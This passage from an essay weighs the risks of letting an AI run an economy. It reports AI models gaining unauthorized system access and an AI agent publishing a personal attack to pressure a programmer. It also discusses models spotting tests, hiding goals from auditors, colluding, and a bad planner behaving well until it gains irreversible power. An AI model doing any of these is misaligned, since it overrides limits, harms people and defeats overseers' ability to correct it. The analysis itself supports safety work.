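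AI companies examine the aims of their models far more closely than any government has examined a procurement system, but they still have no reliable method for doing so. Anthropic (2025) called the science of alignment evaluations "new and far from mature" when it described an exercise in which it and OpenAI tested each other's models. It thought that keeping so much of this research inside companies created blind spots.

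On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during security tests. It is reassuring that the company looked for such incidents, published what it found and notified those affected. But the incidents show that a leading developer could not yet count on its models to stay within limits.

A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed notes that the Vending-Bench results followed within days. Both findings could be correct, because a model that rarely deceives people in ordinary conversation might deceive them often when it is judged only on its bank balance. A planner's job would be much closer to the second situation.

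For this reason, developers also look for bad behaviour deliberately. In summer 2026, Anthropic (2026) tested models from six companies in simulations designed to bring out serious misalignment. Such tests can show that a kind of misbehaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in normal use. Anthropic also cites a real case in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer to pressure him into accepting its code.

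Rare failures are easy to miss, even in large datasets. Anthropic found its three incidents of unauthorized access by searching about 141,000 records of security tests. If each incident was in a single record, a random sample of 300 records would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Anthropic also left a set of records out of the search, and found a fourth incident among them only while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

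More capable models will probably be better at recognizing tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model at the time would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

Evidence from inside a model could help, since an AI that keeps its intentions out of what it writes may still have to represent them internally. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its internal numerical activity into readable text. If this worked for an AI planner, people could check whether it was thinking about an audit when it published its figures. But they would need to know that the translation was complete and accurate, and the obvious way to check is to compare it with the planner's behaviour. A superintelligence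 might also use ideas that have no good translation.

### Markets can drift as well

Even someone with strong doubts about a planner has to compare it with the alternative, which may also be getting worse. *Ascended Economy?*, a speculative essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, nearly everyone involved has a human purpose, from the inventor who wants to improve the world to the parent who drives a child to football. Then the company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, an automated fund buys its shares, and its only remaining customers are automated trucking firms. Each change raises profits, but by the end no part of the business serves people.

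The essay also describes how such an economy could sustain itself. One company mines steel and trades it for robots made by another. Both companies could grow indefinitely without human customers.

The essay then gives some good replies. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so every chain of purchases should end with a human customer. Every chain of shareholders should end with a human owner too. A closed loop of steel and robots would therefore arise only by accident. The remaining concern in the essay is that small errors could accumulate along the chain. For example, if each of a hundred layers of companies passed on 99% of what its customers wanted, only about 37% would reach the top layer. Real supply chains do not seem to decay like this, because a battery that does not work is easy to notice at every stage. The danger is greater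 for things that nobody in the chain checks, such as whether the final product does its buyers any good.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work and pay most of the tax, that dependence weakens, and people may lose influence over institutions even if no AI tries to take power. Markets would still respond to spending, but ordinary people would account for a shrinking share of it.

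Governments could give everybody a share of the machines, through taxes and a basic income or by distributing company stock. That would keep up ordinary people's spending power and be much simpler than building a trustworthy planner. But people might not be able to keep these shares once nobody needed their work, because past redistribution often followed strikes and other pressure from people who could withhold something. Voters would have to secure their claims while they still had influence.

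*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will probably learn to pursue growth too, at the expense of people and the environment. It says AI should aim for *satisficing* instead of maximizing anything. Satisficing means meeting several minimum standards at once without exceeding environmental limits.

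In the bread-and-medicine economy, a satisficing planner might have to supply at least 30 bread and 20 medicine while producing no more than 35 units of smoke. It could do this with resources to spare and would have no reason to push further. But minimums of 45 bread and 30 medicine would take 105 units of labour, and only 100 exist. The planner would then need weights again to decide which shortage was worse. A very capable planner might also take extreme steps to make sure it met its standards, such as seizing control of anything that could disrupt the bread supply.

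Changing the economic system would not by itself remove the problem of proxies. Soviet factories had no private shareholders and still made overly heavy chandeliers. O'Neill and colleagues are more persuasive about incentives. Companies that compete to release AI first have less time to test it, which would make a planner built by one of them more likely to be bad.

The handover rule can take the drift of markets into account. Suppose there is a chance m that the economy would suffer the loss L even without a planner, and that otherwise things would stay as they are. Handing over then pays if

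p < (G + m × L) / (G + L)

With L at twenty times G and m at 10%, the limit rises from 4.8% to about 14%. But this calculation assumes that a drifting market does as much harm as a bad planner. A market usually drifts slowly enough for people to notice, and it has no central controller that might resist reform. There are also alternatives to both an unreformed market and a planner, including pollution charges, wider share ownership and stricter rules for AI companies.

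### One planner or several

A government could also divide the work among several competing AIs. If one failed, the others could keep goods moving, and people could compare their results. McAllester's theorem is a reminder that competition alone would not give them better goals. But competition might still protect people against a fault in any one AI.

Dividing an economy among several AIs protects people more if the AIs don't fail together. Suppose five AIs each run a fifth of the economy, and each has a 5% chance of being bad. If these chances are independent, there is only about a 0.1% chance that three or more are bad. If all five are copies of the same model, there is a 5% chance that they are all bad, the same as with a single planner. Even if the chances are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one AI is bad, so having five is safer only if the good ones can contain a bad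 one.

Project Vend has a small example of AIs failing together. In the second phase, Claudius got an AI manager named Seymour Cash, which was supposed to stop it from giving money away. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the two sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that both were the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. In its report on the first phase, Anthropic had already warned that mistakes could spread through an economy if many AI agents were based on similar models.

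Competing AIs may also collude against their customers, as they did in Andon Labs' simulations. Human competition authorities look for emails and secret meetings, but AIs might be able to coordinate just by predicting one another. Replacing the least profitable AI in each round may also favor those that cut corners. Several AIs from different developers, with different training and no private way to communicate, would probably be safer than one planner, but using several copies of the same AI would mainly create the appearance of diversity.

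### Adopting a planner in stages

Since no single test would be convincing, a cautious government would hand over power gradually and look for different evidence at each stage.

| Stage | What it could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Whether its forecasts and proposals are better than those of officials | What it would do with power of its own |
| One sector | Whether its plans still work when people try to game them | Effects that appear only when it runs the whole economy |
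| Wider powers that expire | Whether it gives up power when people ask | Whether it would do so once it could refuse |
| Independent audits throughout | Bad aims that auditors know how to find | Aims that a much more intelligent system can hide from them |

O'Neill and colleagues would stop at something like the first stage. They prefer "tool AI", which helps people solve specific problems, to AI agents that act on their own. AI tools would offer a range of policies, and the public would deliberate and choose among them. This leaves the final decision with people, although whoever draws up the list of options can influence which one wins. Officials may also start to approve the AI's advice automatically. A good test at this stage is to record the AI's and the officials' forecasts in advance, so that nobody can later misstate what either predicted.

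For the second stage, the AI might set pollution charges in 20 river basins chosen at random, while officials set them in 20 others. After five years, people could compare the health of the rivers and the output of local firms. But some polluting firms might move to the basins where officials set the charges. The AI's rivers would then look cleaner even though the country's total pollution had not fallen, and that benefit would vanish if the AI set the charges everywhere. During the trial, the AI could also still learn from market prices, which a planner in charge of the whole economy might replace.

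Powers that expire help mainly by lowering L. If the legislature had to renew the AI's authority every year, and officials could take over at short notice, a bad planner might do damage worth twice G instead of twenty times G. People could then reasonably accept much more doubt about its aims. But they would have to check that the powers could still be taken back, because the skills and institutions needed to replace the planner may disappear even while its authority is renewed every year.

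Audits are the only item in the table that examines aims directly, and what auditors can find depends heavily on their access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's inner workings and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The auditors of an economic planner would therefore need full access, the power to run tests without warning, and funding that neither the developer nor the planner controlled. Even then, their task would be harder than the one in the study, because the four teams knew there was something to find and were far more capable than the model.

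A bad planner that understood the whole programme would have every reason to behave well until the last stage, so its record in the earlier stages would look the same as a good planner's. Granting powers that people cannot take back is also the one step that nobody can try out first. A government could decline to take that step. It would lose whatever extra a planner could achieve with permanent authority, but could still keep most of the benefits of good advice and well-chosen pollution charges.
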